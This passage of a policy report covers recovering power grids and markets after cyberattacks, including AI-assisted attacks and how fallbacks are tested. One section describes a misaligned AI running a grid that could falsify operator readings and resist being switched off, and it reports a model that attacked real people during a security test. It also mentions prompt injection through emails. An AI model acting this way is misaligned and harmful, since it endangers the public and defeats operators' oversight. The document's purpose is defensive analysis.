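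The attempt failed because the attackers' software contained errors, and the software also disrupted fewer control systems than they had intended. Slowik accepts that other safeguards might have prevented the damage anyway. He inferred the attackers' aim from their tools and the order in which they used them, so his account is an interpretation. It is convincing, though, because disabling a relay does little to prolong a blackout unless someone then reconnects the equipment.

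If he is right, the attackers planned to exploit the speed that had made the 2015 restoration a success. Crews normally take a relay with no fault indication as a sign that the line is probably safe, but a disabled relay gives no indication either. Crews could check that each relay works before closing the breaker. In the earlier example, six crews spent 200 minutes visiting 30 substations. A ten-minute check at each one would add 50 minutes. That delay is short compared with a two-year wait for a transformer, but the company would have to accept it while its customers were without power.

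The second attack, in 2017, targeted a safety system directly. The victim was a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia, according to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). Its safety system was a set of controllers that shut the plant down when conditions became dangerous. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that the attackers installed malware that gave them complete remote control of these controllers. US prosecutors, quoted in TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*, allege that the attackers designed the malware to stop the safety system from working, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby.

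Bugs in the malware exposed the attack: several controllers detected an anomaly, the plant automatically shut down safely, and investigators then found the malware. The attackers later broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded. Staff who expect the next emergency to resemble the last one would be badly prepared for attackers who have studied their response.

The plant survived because it had a safe state to fall back to. A market has one too, but a grid does not.

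### Provoking a halt or disturbing a restart

An attacker could stop a market without breaking into an exchange by pushing prices down far enough to trigger an automatic halt. Halting the whole US market this way would be expensive. In 2010, a $4.1 billion sale of futures helped push the S&P 500 just past what is now the first threshold for a market-wide halt. An attacker would need a similar sum, an already fragile market, or control over many firms' trading programs. Pausing one small company's shares would be far cheaper, and one more pause might attract little attention among the 43 or so that occur on an average day.

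Research on the magnet effect examines whether prices fall faster as they near a halt threshold. If they do, an attacker has to push them only part of the way to trigger a halt. US rules limit the harm by allowing each of the shorter halts only once a day. An attacker who could close the whole market day after day would do serious damage, but regulators would have the nights in between to find the source.

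A grid is easier to disturb during a restart because each new island has so little generation running. Even without an attacker, relays can act wrongly while operators re-energise the network. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, blames such errors for delays in restoring power after recent large blackouts, including those of 2003 in North America and Italy. The restoration model from Sandia National Laboratories accounts for deliberate threats during a black start, but so far only on small test networks.

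Operators would also struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary fault. At Chile's Rapel station, eight attempts to connect a generator failed with no attacker involved. After a suspected attack, operators would have to decide after each such failure whether to try again or stop and inspect the equipment. An attacker could delay a restart just by making them suspicious.

Attackers could also provoke a stop by triggering automatic defences against intruders. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a program that reads six counts of network traffic and decides whether to reboot a live industrial process. Rebooting can remove an intruder, but if an attacker learned to make normal traffic look suspicious, the program would keep interrupting the process. A limit on how often the program may act, like the one on market-wide halts, would reduce this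 risk.

### Who moves last

Planners can treat an attack on a grid as a game with three moves. The defender chooses preparations $x$, such as extra crews. The attacker sees them and chooses an attack $y$. The defender then sees the damage and chooses how to restore the grid, $z$. If $L$ is the length of the outage, the best preparations solve

$$\min_x\,\max_y\,\min_z\; L(x,y,z)$$

Suppose a region has three cranking paths. With all crews working on one path, the restart takes four hours on path A and five hours on either B or C (these times are invented). If an accident blocks one path at random, the operators can use A two times out of three, so the restart takes 4 hours 20 minutes on average. An attacker who can block one path will choose A, so the restart takes five hours. In this version of the game, the attacker's planning adds only 40 minutes, because the operators move last and can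 work around the damage.

If the attacker can move again after seeing the restoration, the problem becomes

$$\min_x\,\max_y\,\min_z\,\max_w\; L(x,y,z,w)$$

where $w$ is the second attack. The extra move can never help the defender, because the attacker always has the option of doing nothing. Suppose the operators send every crew to path B and the attacker blocks it just before they finish. They have lost five hours and need another five for path C. The restart takes ten hours, and most substation batteries last only eight.

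The operators could instead split their crews between B and C. Suppose each path then takes 7.5 hours, since some of the work goes no faster with more people. The attacker can block only one, so the restart takes at most 7.5 hours and the batteries last. If no second attack comes, splitting the crews will have delayed the restart by 2.5 hours. A plan designed for accidents would put all the crews on one path. That is the right choice after a storm, but it is risky when an attacker is still watching and can block that path.

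How often an attacker can act during a restart depends on how fast each side works. If a human team needs six hours to understand the response and plan its next attack, a five-hour restart finishes before the team can act again. An AI system that needs half an hour could act about nine times. This difference in speed is the main reason to treat an AI attacker as more than a cheaper version of a human one.

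Crews can also disconnect SCADA and set the breakers to local control, after which a remote attacker can neither see the restoration nor reopen the breakers. Manual switching is slow, but it may let the defender restore power without the attacker undoing the work.

### Outside attackers who use AI

To damage a grid, an outside attacker has to get into the network and understand the equipment it controls, and understanding the equipment has often been harder. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) points out that this knowledge takes years in the industry to acquire, and attackers have generally not had that time. Dragos attributes the success of the 2015 attack in Ukraine to six months of study, not to sophisticated malware.

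AI can now supply some of this knowledge. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave 10 AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. The tests included 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan. Three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among models with freely downloadable weights, the best non-American one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%.

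Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker ones lacked the ability or refused to help. The models only had to write plans, which might not have worked on real equipment. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools could have raised the scores.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models by having them attack simulated networks. One of these networks, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system and takes seven steps to compromise. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released up to February 2026, the most recent of which completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had also failed to finish, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network,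 not on the industrial equipment. In later tests, Mythos Preview completed all seven steps in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. Two later models beat that trend. NERC lets grid companies go five years between checks of their restoration plans, long enough for twelve doublings at the estimated rate. The trend may not last that long, but a plan could easily become outdated between checks.

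By December 2026 AISI had moved on to a much harder test, a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

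AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The most important limitation for judging recovery is that nobody was defending the network. AISI measured how well the models overcame fixed obstacles, but people change a grid as they restore it, which might make it either more confusing to an attacker or easier to exploit.

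A test by the consultancy Booz Allen comes closer to an adaptive attack on physical equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory. They navigated unfamiliar systems, changed their approach when blocked and moved equipment within minutes. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. At that speed, an attacker could act several times during almost any restoration. But a laboratory is much simpler than a regional grid, and moving one piece of equipment falls far short of keeping a region without power.

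Attackers outside the laboratory have achieved much less. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone using AI models broke into nine Mexican government bodies. At Monterrey's water utility, the intruder was at first looking for data to steal, with no apparent plan to attack the water system. Help Net Security reports that Claude identified the network's connection to industrial equipment as valuable, and the intruder then tried to reach that equipment.

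*AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) describes attacks on US water systems in the summer of 2026, when officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated program against a common type of industrial device. The attacks changed water pressure in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Experts told Sabin that AI had mainly reduced the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses.

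The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes AI-driven attacks on several infrastructure sectors since at least October. A Trump administration executive order directs agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The signs the FBI lists, such as rapid changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords, show adaptation on a small scale. The techniques it describes involve login pages, cloud systems and data theft, not breakers or generators. The warning is good evidence that attackers use AI this way, but not that they can stop a grid from recovering.

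A few companies may not control the most capable models for long. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimate that freely downloadable models have the cyber ability that leading closed models had four to seven months earlier. Users can remove the safeguards from these models and run them privately. If a closed model can disrupt a restoration, utilities might have only a few months to prepare before many more people can use a downloadable model that can do the same.

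### An AI that already operates the system

A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its operators did not intend, would be in a stronger position if it already ran the grid. It would have a current model of the network, access to the restoration plan and control over what operators see on their screens. An outside attacker would need time to get any of these and would risk detection while trying.

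This undermines all five assumptions. Operators might not know the AI was the cause. If they did, switching it off could black out a grid that has no other way to run. They would then have to restart with readings, settings and procedures that the AI might have altered over months or years. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than suddenly, and gradual changes get copied into every backup.

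Restoring the AI itself would also be risky. The Ukrainian companies went without remote control for more than two months, partly because they feared the attackers were still in their networks. A company that only AI could operate couldn't wait that long, because it would have no other way to supply its customers.

No AI system is publicly known to have worked against the operators of a grid or an exchange, and grid operators still mostly use AI for advice. The evidence for this danger comes from models doing other work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which an Anthropic model tried to attack real people unconnected to the AISI security test it was taking. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations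 where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies.

The incident makes it harder to assume that an AI system given control of a power grid would stay within its instructions, or that models from different companies would fail independently. It does not show that a model would sabotage a grid. A company that divides its grid between five copies of the same model has much less protection than it would with five unrelated systems.

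An outsider might also take over a company's own AI. The FBI warns that attackers can make an AI tool take unauthorised actions by hiding instructions in emails or invoices it reads. It advises companies to design any system that reads untrusted material so that it cannot change settings without a person's approval. On a grid, this rule would remove much of the danger but also rule out autonomous control by any AI that reads outside messages.

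### What still favours the defenders

Repair crews and hand-operated switches are the best protection because no attacker can reach them through a network, however capable the attacker's AI is. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) stresses that restoration depends on skilled line crews and electricians, and on agreements between companies to lend each other staff.

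But an attacker can still reach the crews indirectly, because they need instructions. Someone who could imitate a dispatcher on the telephone might send them to the wrong substation or have them close the wrong breaker. Passwords agreed in advance would help. Utilities can also count less on borrowing crews in a widespread attack than after a storm, because other companies may keep their crews at home if they expect to be attacked next.

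Attacks on infrastructure have also often fallen short of their aims. The attackers in Kyiv in 2016 made coding errors, those at the Saudi plant set off a safe shutdown, and those in Poland in 2025 failed to cut off electricity. Industrial equipment varies from site to site and usually has several layers of protection, so an attacker has to get many details right without being able to practise. This gives defenders an advantage, but it is probably shrinking because AI is good at finding bugs in attack programs. AI is less likely to help with details that nobody has written down, such as how an old generator at a particular station behaves.

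Defenders can also use AI. In a two-week trial, AISI used AI models to search its own cloud systems for errors and fixed several real ones. According to Anthropic, a US national laboratory used the company's Claude AI to rehearse an attack on a model water-treatment plant in three hours instead of several weeks. The US Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes a department programme to protect energy systems from AI and to use AI to protect them.

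It isn't clear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Defenders know their own systems and can search them for weaknesses legally and openly. But they also have to fix what they find. Testing or upgrading industrial equipment can interrupt the service it provides, and many water and power companies have few staff and little money, as Sabin notes. An attacker can use a flaw on the day an AI model finds it, while a utility may have to wait for the next planned shutdown to fix it. AI may therefore help attackers more for some years, even if it eventually makes infrastructure much safer.

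Finally, an AI system in a blacked-out region stops when its backup power runs out, which limits how long a misaligned one could obstruct the people restarting the grid. But an outside attacker's AI can run in another country, where the blackout doesn't affect it. And a company that depended on AI to run its grid would have good reason to give the AI's data centre its best backup power and to reconnect it first.

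## Testing a fallback before relying on it

A recovery plan that looks sound can fail because a battery is dead or the only up-to-date diagram is on a computer that has lost power. A company can find such weaknesses before a real failure by deliberately removing the automation and seeing how much its staff can do without it. Several organisations run exercises like this for power grids and financial markets but have published little about how long recovery took.

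### How to run the test

The company should first name the failure it wants to survive. A sudden loss of SCADA is fairly simple to handle because staff notice it at once, but false readings are harder. In *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), Walter Weiss of DARPA, the US military's research agency, gives the example of a screen showing that a dead substation has power, so nobody goes to restore it.

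Next, the company takes the automation away from the people being tested. The automation can keep running in another room, where observers intervene only to protect customers or equipment. They record each intervention as a failure of the fallback.

The company then removes every tool that shares the automation's network or power supply. These may include internet telephones, electronic diagrams, door badges and the list of crew members' phone numbers. In Chile, Transelec lost SCADA and its direct telephone lines together because both depended on one building. If an AI system that runs the grid and another that drafts switching orders use the same supplier's servers, the company has to remove both.

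Ideally, staff do not know the date of the test in advance. The company measures the time from when the automation stops, even if the first crew needs an hour to assemble, until the last essential customer has a stable supply. It then compares that time with how long its batteries last.

Finally, observers record the steps that staff skipped, the questions they could not answer without help and the readings they accepted without checking. The company then fixes these problems and tests those parts of the fallback again.

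A single pass is weak evidence. If a fallback fails with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A fallback that fails one time in five would still pass three yearly tests in a row about half the time. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time, the company would need 59 straight passes. Recording how long each test takes is more useful than recording only whether it passed. If the batteries last eight hours, a crew that finishes in four can absorb a setback, but one that needs seven and a half probably can't, even though both would pass.

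### What each kind of test can prove

| Test | What people do | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through a scenario | Who decides, who calls whom and which steps the plan omits | Whether anyone can carry out the steps, and how long they take |
| Simulator | Operate a model of the system | Whether operators find the fault and choose safe actions in time | Whether the real equipment behaves like the model |
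| Partial live | Work one real substation, generator or backup site without its usual automation | Whether that equipment works and staff can use it | Whether the parts work together |
| Full live | Stop the whole system and restore it | Whether the complete recovery path works that day | Whether it would work in worse weather or against an attacker |

The tests lower in the table cost more and carry more risk, so it makes sense to correct wrong phone numbers in a tabletop exercise before sending out crews. The required black-start tests are partial live tests. A full live test of a large grid would black out its customers, so the nearest practical substitute is a test on a small grid with no customers.

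### Restarting a small grid under attack

DARPA built such a grid for RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems), a programme to restart a grid while an attack continues. E&E News reports that the programme began with a $77 million funding announcement in 2015. It aimed to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider. A University of Illinois team designed miniature substations, joined by power lines into a cranking path. DARPA installed them on Plum Island, a restricted government island near New York. DARPA held seven exercises between 2017 and 2020.

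The exercise of November 2018 used live lines at 13.2 kilovolts. In the scenario, parts of the US grid had been without power for a month and the batteries at power stations and substations were drained. Utility staff and researchers worked together in two mock companies. One company had orders to keep power flowing to a disused laboratory whatever else happened. Electric fans inflated three figures outside the laboratory, so anyone could see whether it had power without relying on a screen.

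That company assumed that its computers were compromised and first restored power by sending people to work the switches. The organisers then kept attacking, including with a program that erased data. One attack opened the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations, and the crews had to start again from nothing (Newman, 2018). The two companies also had to synchronise their systems (CyberScoop).

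These exercises come closer than any real blackout to testing recovery against an adaptive adversary, because the attackers could see power return and act again. They also show that operators can lose power again after restoring it by hand. But the grid was tiny, and the researchers who had built the recovery tools were there to operate them.

DARPA removed that help in the last exercise, in October 2020. Volunteers from utilities and the National Guard ran the tools themselves for five days, in a scenario with three companies. Weiss considered this the main change, because research tools often work only for the people who made them. Repeated tests also improved the equipment. A sensor that detects abnormal software from a controller's radio emissions was not tough enough for outdoor use at its first exercise, but by the last one it was reliable enough to send the teams warnings.

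During manual restoration without SCADA or an EMS, engineers have to model the grid by hand from incomplete data, which can take weeks for tens of thousands of points. A prototype that Carnegie Mellon University developed under the programme could help. It runs on an ordinary laptop and cuts a modelling job of several days to minutes or seconds. A company could keep the laptop disconnected until it was needed, although the model would still depend on the readings that crews phone in.

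DARPA concluded that the tools can catch threats on a grid, but its account gives no restoration times, so it does not show whether a real utility would meet the seven-day goal.

The US Department of Energy has continued the exercises under the name Liberty Eclipse and held the first full-scale one in 2022. Huffman (2026), in *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island*, describes a five-day event with more than 300 people on the island. Three teams defended live substations against attackers who ranged from noisy amateurs to a stealthy group trying to cause physical effects. The utilities helped arrange the island's grid to resemble their own, so their lessons should transfer better than those from a generic laboratory. Huffman reports what participants thought of the training, but not how quickly they restored power.

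The attackers in these exercises have been human teams, who prepare their scenarios months ahead. To test a restart against an AI attacker, the organisers would need to let current AI models choose new attacks while the crews worked.

### GridEx

Far more companies take part in GridEx, which E-ISAC holds every two years. The American Public Power Association reports that more than 370 organisations joined GridEx VIII on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48% more than in 2023. They used their own emergency plans to respond to a simulated series of cyber and physical attacks, and a tabletop exercise followed on 20 November. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) mentions a sporting event, drones and military threats in the scenario.

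GridEx is good at exposing dependencies between companies. In 2021 participants agreed that losing communications would essentially halt restoration, Utility Dive reports. The eight companies in the 2017 FERC study were more optimistic and expected radios and satellite phones to be enough. After the 2023 exercise, the organisers recommended that the industry plan for a complete loss of the data links between control centres, according to the American Public Power Association. Those links have several layers of backup, but participants feared that one fault could disable all of them.

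A simulation cannot show that a switch has seized or that a crew doesn't know the way to a substation. Companies can still use GridEx, a simulated exercise, to satisfy some testing rules. Graham explains in *GridEx VIII* that NERC's standards require companies to test their cyber incident response plans every 15 or 36 months, depending on the standard. E-ISAC offers small utilities a reduced version of the exercise and a ready-made tabletop, and either can count towards those tests. This gives a company with few staff a manageable way to start, but it could meet the requirements for years without anyone operating a breaker by hand.

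### Backup sites in financial markets

US financial firms test their backups together on a Saturday each October. SIFMA's *2025 Securities Industry Business Continuity Test* (2026), from the trade association that runs the event, reports that about 100 securities firms and more than 80 market organisations took part on 25 October 2025. They tested about 1,100 connections, and about 98% worked. The causes of the roughly 22 failures included faulty connections and settings at firms, and backup systems that would not start.

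The 98% figure is generous because SIFMA counted a connection as successful even if staff had to fix a problem during the test. Some of those connections would have failed at the start of a real emergency. Firms sent scripted orders, and a connection counted even if only one of the two sides was using its backup. Many exchanges normally run two sites at once and shift traffic automatically if one fails, but the test did not require them to shut down a site to check that this works. Participation was also voluntary, so the least prepared firms may have stayed away.

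SEC rules separately require exchanges and other important market organisations to test their backups each year with selected members. SIFMA says the 2025 tests included simulated trading days. But its *Reg SCI vs Industry Test 2026* (2026) explains that each organisation tests its own backup rather than taking part in an integrated test of the whole industry. The latest round took place on 24 October 2026, and SIFMA announced that its part had succeeded (Traders Magazine, *SIFMA Conducts Successful Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test*, 2026).

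These tests are good evidence that firms can survive a fire or flood at a data centre, but much weaker evidence that they can survive faulty software, because a backup site usually runs the same programs as the main one. If Knight Capital had moved its trading to an identical backup in 2012, the same code could have kept sending orders. A trading firm also needs a drill in which staff cancel every order, disconnect the program and work out what the firm owns within a time limit.

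### Designing a fallback that can pass

If a test shows that staff cannot recover from a certain failure, the company may have to change its equipment. Idaho National Laboratory's method for choosing what to change is called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. A team picks the few events that would do the most serious harm, such as the loss of several large transformers. The team assumes that a skilled attacker will get into the network. It maps the equipment, software, suppliers and people involved, works out how an attacker could cause each event, and then redesigns the system to prevent or limit the damage. The method needs scarce specialists and covers only the events the team thinks of. Its results would also be valuable to an attacker who stole them.

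One possible change is a hard-wired limit, such as a relay that stops a breaker from connecting a generator that is out of step with the grid. The relay can compare the voltages on the breaker's two sides, and engineers can wire its contact into the breaker's closing circuit so that no computer command can bypass it. It must also be impossible to change the relay's setting over the network.

A fixed limit can block a necessary action when conditions are unusual. During a black start, crews have to connect live equipment to dead lines, which have no voltage for a relay to compare with the live side. A relay not designed for this case would prevent the restart. Changing a physical limit also means sending someone to every site that has one.

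Offline copies of settings are cheaper. The company needs copies of its relay settings, network model, control software and substation diagrams on storage that stays disconnected, and a paper copy of the cranking path as well. It should keep several old versions in case an error has spread into the newest one. Most of the expense is staff time spent keeping the copies current and loading them onto spare devices to check that they work. The company also needs those spares for recovery, because a copy can't restore a device that is beyond repair, as some were in Ukraine in 2015.

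### The US pilot on analogue controls

The Ukrainian crews' success with hand-operated equipment led some US specialists to argue for bringing more of it back. E&E News describes a paper by Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman that proposed putting people and non-programmable controls on the most vital parts of the grid. One of the three recalled a worker who used to sleep at the substation and change settings when told to.

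PubKGroup reports that senators introduced a bill to have national laboratories test such controls, an approach its backers called "retro". An earlier version, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 115-246*, required a final report on the feasibility of each method studied. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) describes a voluntary two-year pilot with $10 million in funding, plus $1.5 million for a working group and reports. Congress then included the programme in the defence authorisation act for 2020.

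The pilot mainly produced documents. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists a national engineering strategy, a searchable set of more than 75 security standards, model designs for secure control networks and 20 categories of vulnerability. These could help engineers design safer equipment. But the list includes no trial of analogue or manual controls, and it describes the final report as "coming soon", so the pilot has not shown how much such controls would help or what they would cost.

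### An acceptance checklist

A company can measure its own fallback before that answer is known. The checklist below uses an invented utility with 500,000 customers and 60 substations, 12 of them on its cranking path. Each two-person crew needs 65 minutes per substation. No regulator sets these pass marks, and another company would need to adjust them to its own restoration plan.

| Item | Pass mark | The utility's figure | Result |
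|---|---|---|---|
| Independent power at every cranking-path substation | 24 hours | 24 hours at nine, 8 hours at three | Fail |
| Voice contact without public networks | 24 hours | 30 hours | Pass |
| People who have switched a substation by hand in the past six months | 48 | 29 | Fail |
| Time to switch all 60 substations | 6 hours | 9 hours 45 minutes | Fail |
| Time since the last live test without SCADA | 12 months | 8 months | Pass |
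| Critical breakers that staff can operate on site with the computers off | 100% | 95% (114 of 120) | Fail |
| Offline copy of relay settings | Under three months old and tested on a spare relay | Two months old, never tested | Fail |

The 24-hour mark for voice contact matches what the European panel recommended after the Iberian blackout. The six-hour mark leaves two hours to spare at substations with eight-hour batteries. Meeting the six-hour mark takes 12 crews, or 48 people over two shifts.

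The utility's summary may overstate its readiness, because only 29 of the 40 trained people it lists have practised recently. That is enough for seven crews per shift to work on the critical breakers, 95% of which can be operated by hand. If the crews start with the cranking path, they finish it in 2 hours 10 minutes. After eight hours, they have switched 49 substations, and the other 11 may be losing battery power. Calling out all 29 people at once would cut the time to switch all 60 substations to 5 hours 25 minutes, but nobody would be rested for the next shift.

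The missing 5% of breakers is a more urgent problem. Suppose all six are at one substation, on the only line out of the utility's black-start station. Until someone repairs that substation's computer, the utility cannot restart its grid, however many crews it has. The utility should therefore judge each item by its weakest point on the recovery path rather than by its average, because a single fault there can block the whole restart.

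### Outages, costs and secrecy

Live tests can cause the outages they are meant to prevent. Suppose the utility tests a substation that serves 2,000 customers, with a 2% chance of cutting them off for an hour. The expected cost is 40 customer-hours. Suppose also that the test has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would delay a full restoration by two hours, and that there is a 2% chance of a blackout before anyone would otherwise have found it. The expected saving is

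$$0.05 \times 0.02 \times 500{,}000 \times 2 = 1{,}000 \text{ customer-hours}$$

On these invented numbers, the test's expected benefit is 25 times its expected harm. But a full live test that blacked out all 500,000 customers for six hours would cause 3 million customer-hours of outage. If the utility has a 2% yearly chance of a 12-hour blackout, it would expect real blackouts to cause that much outage in 25 years. Utilities are right to refuse such a test, but by the same reasoning they have little excuse to avoid partial ones, especially at substations already out of service for maintenance.

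Manual equipment also competes with other security measures for funding. Cris Thomas, a security strategist quoted by E&E News, called it "a step backward" to pursue manual operation at the expense of cyberdefences, and preferred better patches and safer code. That is reasonable for most of the grid, where patches protect customers every day and hand controls might never be needed, but the argument is much weaker for equipment that can block a restart.

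The checklist can reduce costs by showing where manual equipment is needed. If hand controls cost $100,000 per substation, equipping all 60 would cost $6 million, but the hypothetical utility needs them at only one. Adding eight people to bring its staff list from 40 to 48 might cost $800,000 a year, so larger batteries could be a better buy.

Publishing test results could help an attacker, particularly if they identify a substation with dead batteries. SIFMA publishes totals and keeps each firm's results confidential, and the Senate bill exempted information shared under the pilot from disclosure laws. But if all results are secret, a company can claim to have a fallback that nobody outside the company has checked. A regulator could send observers to the tests, see the full results and publish only which items each company passed, once the company has had time to fix the rest.
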